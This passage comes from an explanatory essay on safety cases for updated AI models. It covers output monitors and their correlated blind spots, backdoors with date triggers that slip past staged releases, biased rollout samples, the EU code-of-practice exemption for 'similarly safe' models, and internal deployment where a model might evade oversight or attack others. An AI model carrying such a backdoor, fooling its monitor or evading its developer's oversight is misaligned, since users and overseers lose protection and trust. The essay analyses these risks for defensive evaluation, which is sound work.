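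A monitor that can block B's answers before users see them could play that part. If B fails once in 10,000 answers and the monitor misses one failure in 100, one answer in a million gets through. This multiplication is valid only if the monitor does equally well on the answers where B fails. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A monitor built from a similar language model could have the same weakness. If it missed half of B's failures, one harmful answer in 20,000 would get through.

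Triggers can also first appear after the release is complete. A backdoor triggered by the year 2027 won't show up during a release that ends in November 2026, and an attacker who knows the trigger can wait until model B serves everyone. A month with no observed bad behavior therefore bounds the rate of bad behavior only for that month's inputs.

The first 1% of traffic may also differ from the rest. If the developer starts with volunteers and moves business customers last, the early sample lacks those customers' system prompts and agent tasks. Drawing it at random from all traffic avoids this, though some customers may refuse to take part. Some harms also take longer to appear than any stage lasts, as when the model writes insecure code that nobody attacks for a year.

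### How current rules treat an update

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a formal reason to show that B resembles a model already assessed. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. These companies commit to having independent outside evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a company can claim an exemption from this testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

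This kind of exemption is reasonable for trivial updates, since a full outside evaluation of each one would take time that evaluators could spend on larger changes. But the decision depends partly on benchmark scores, and B in the running example would meet a benchmark condition despite its three faults because it matches A on every prompt. The code sets other conditions too, and whether they would prevent B from being exempted depends on what the developer knows about the update. The exemption also removes the outside evaluators, who might have searched for differences that the developer's prompts missed.

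OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models. It applies to covered models deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal deployment, where the risk is that a model evades the company's oversight. Internal use matters because an updated model can do harm before customers have access to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time, so a safety argument that began with the public release would have come too late.
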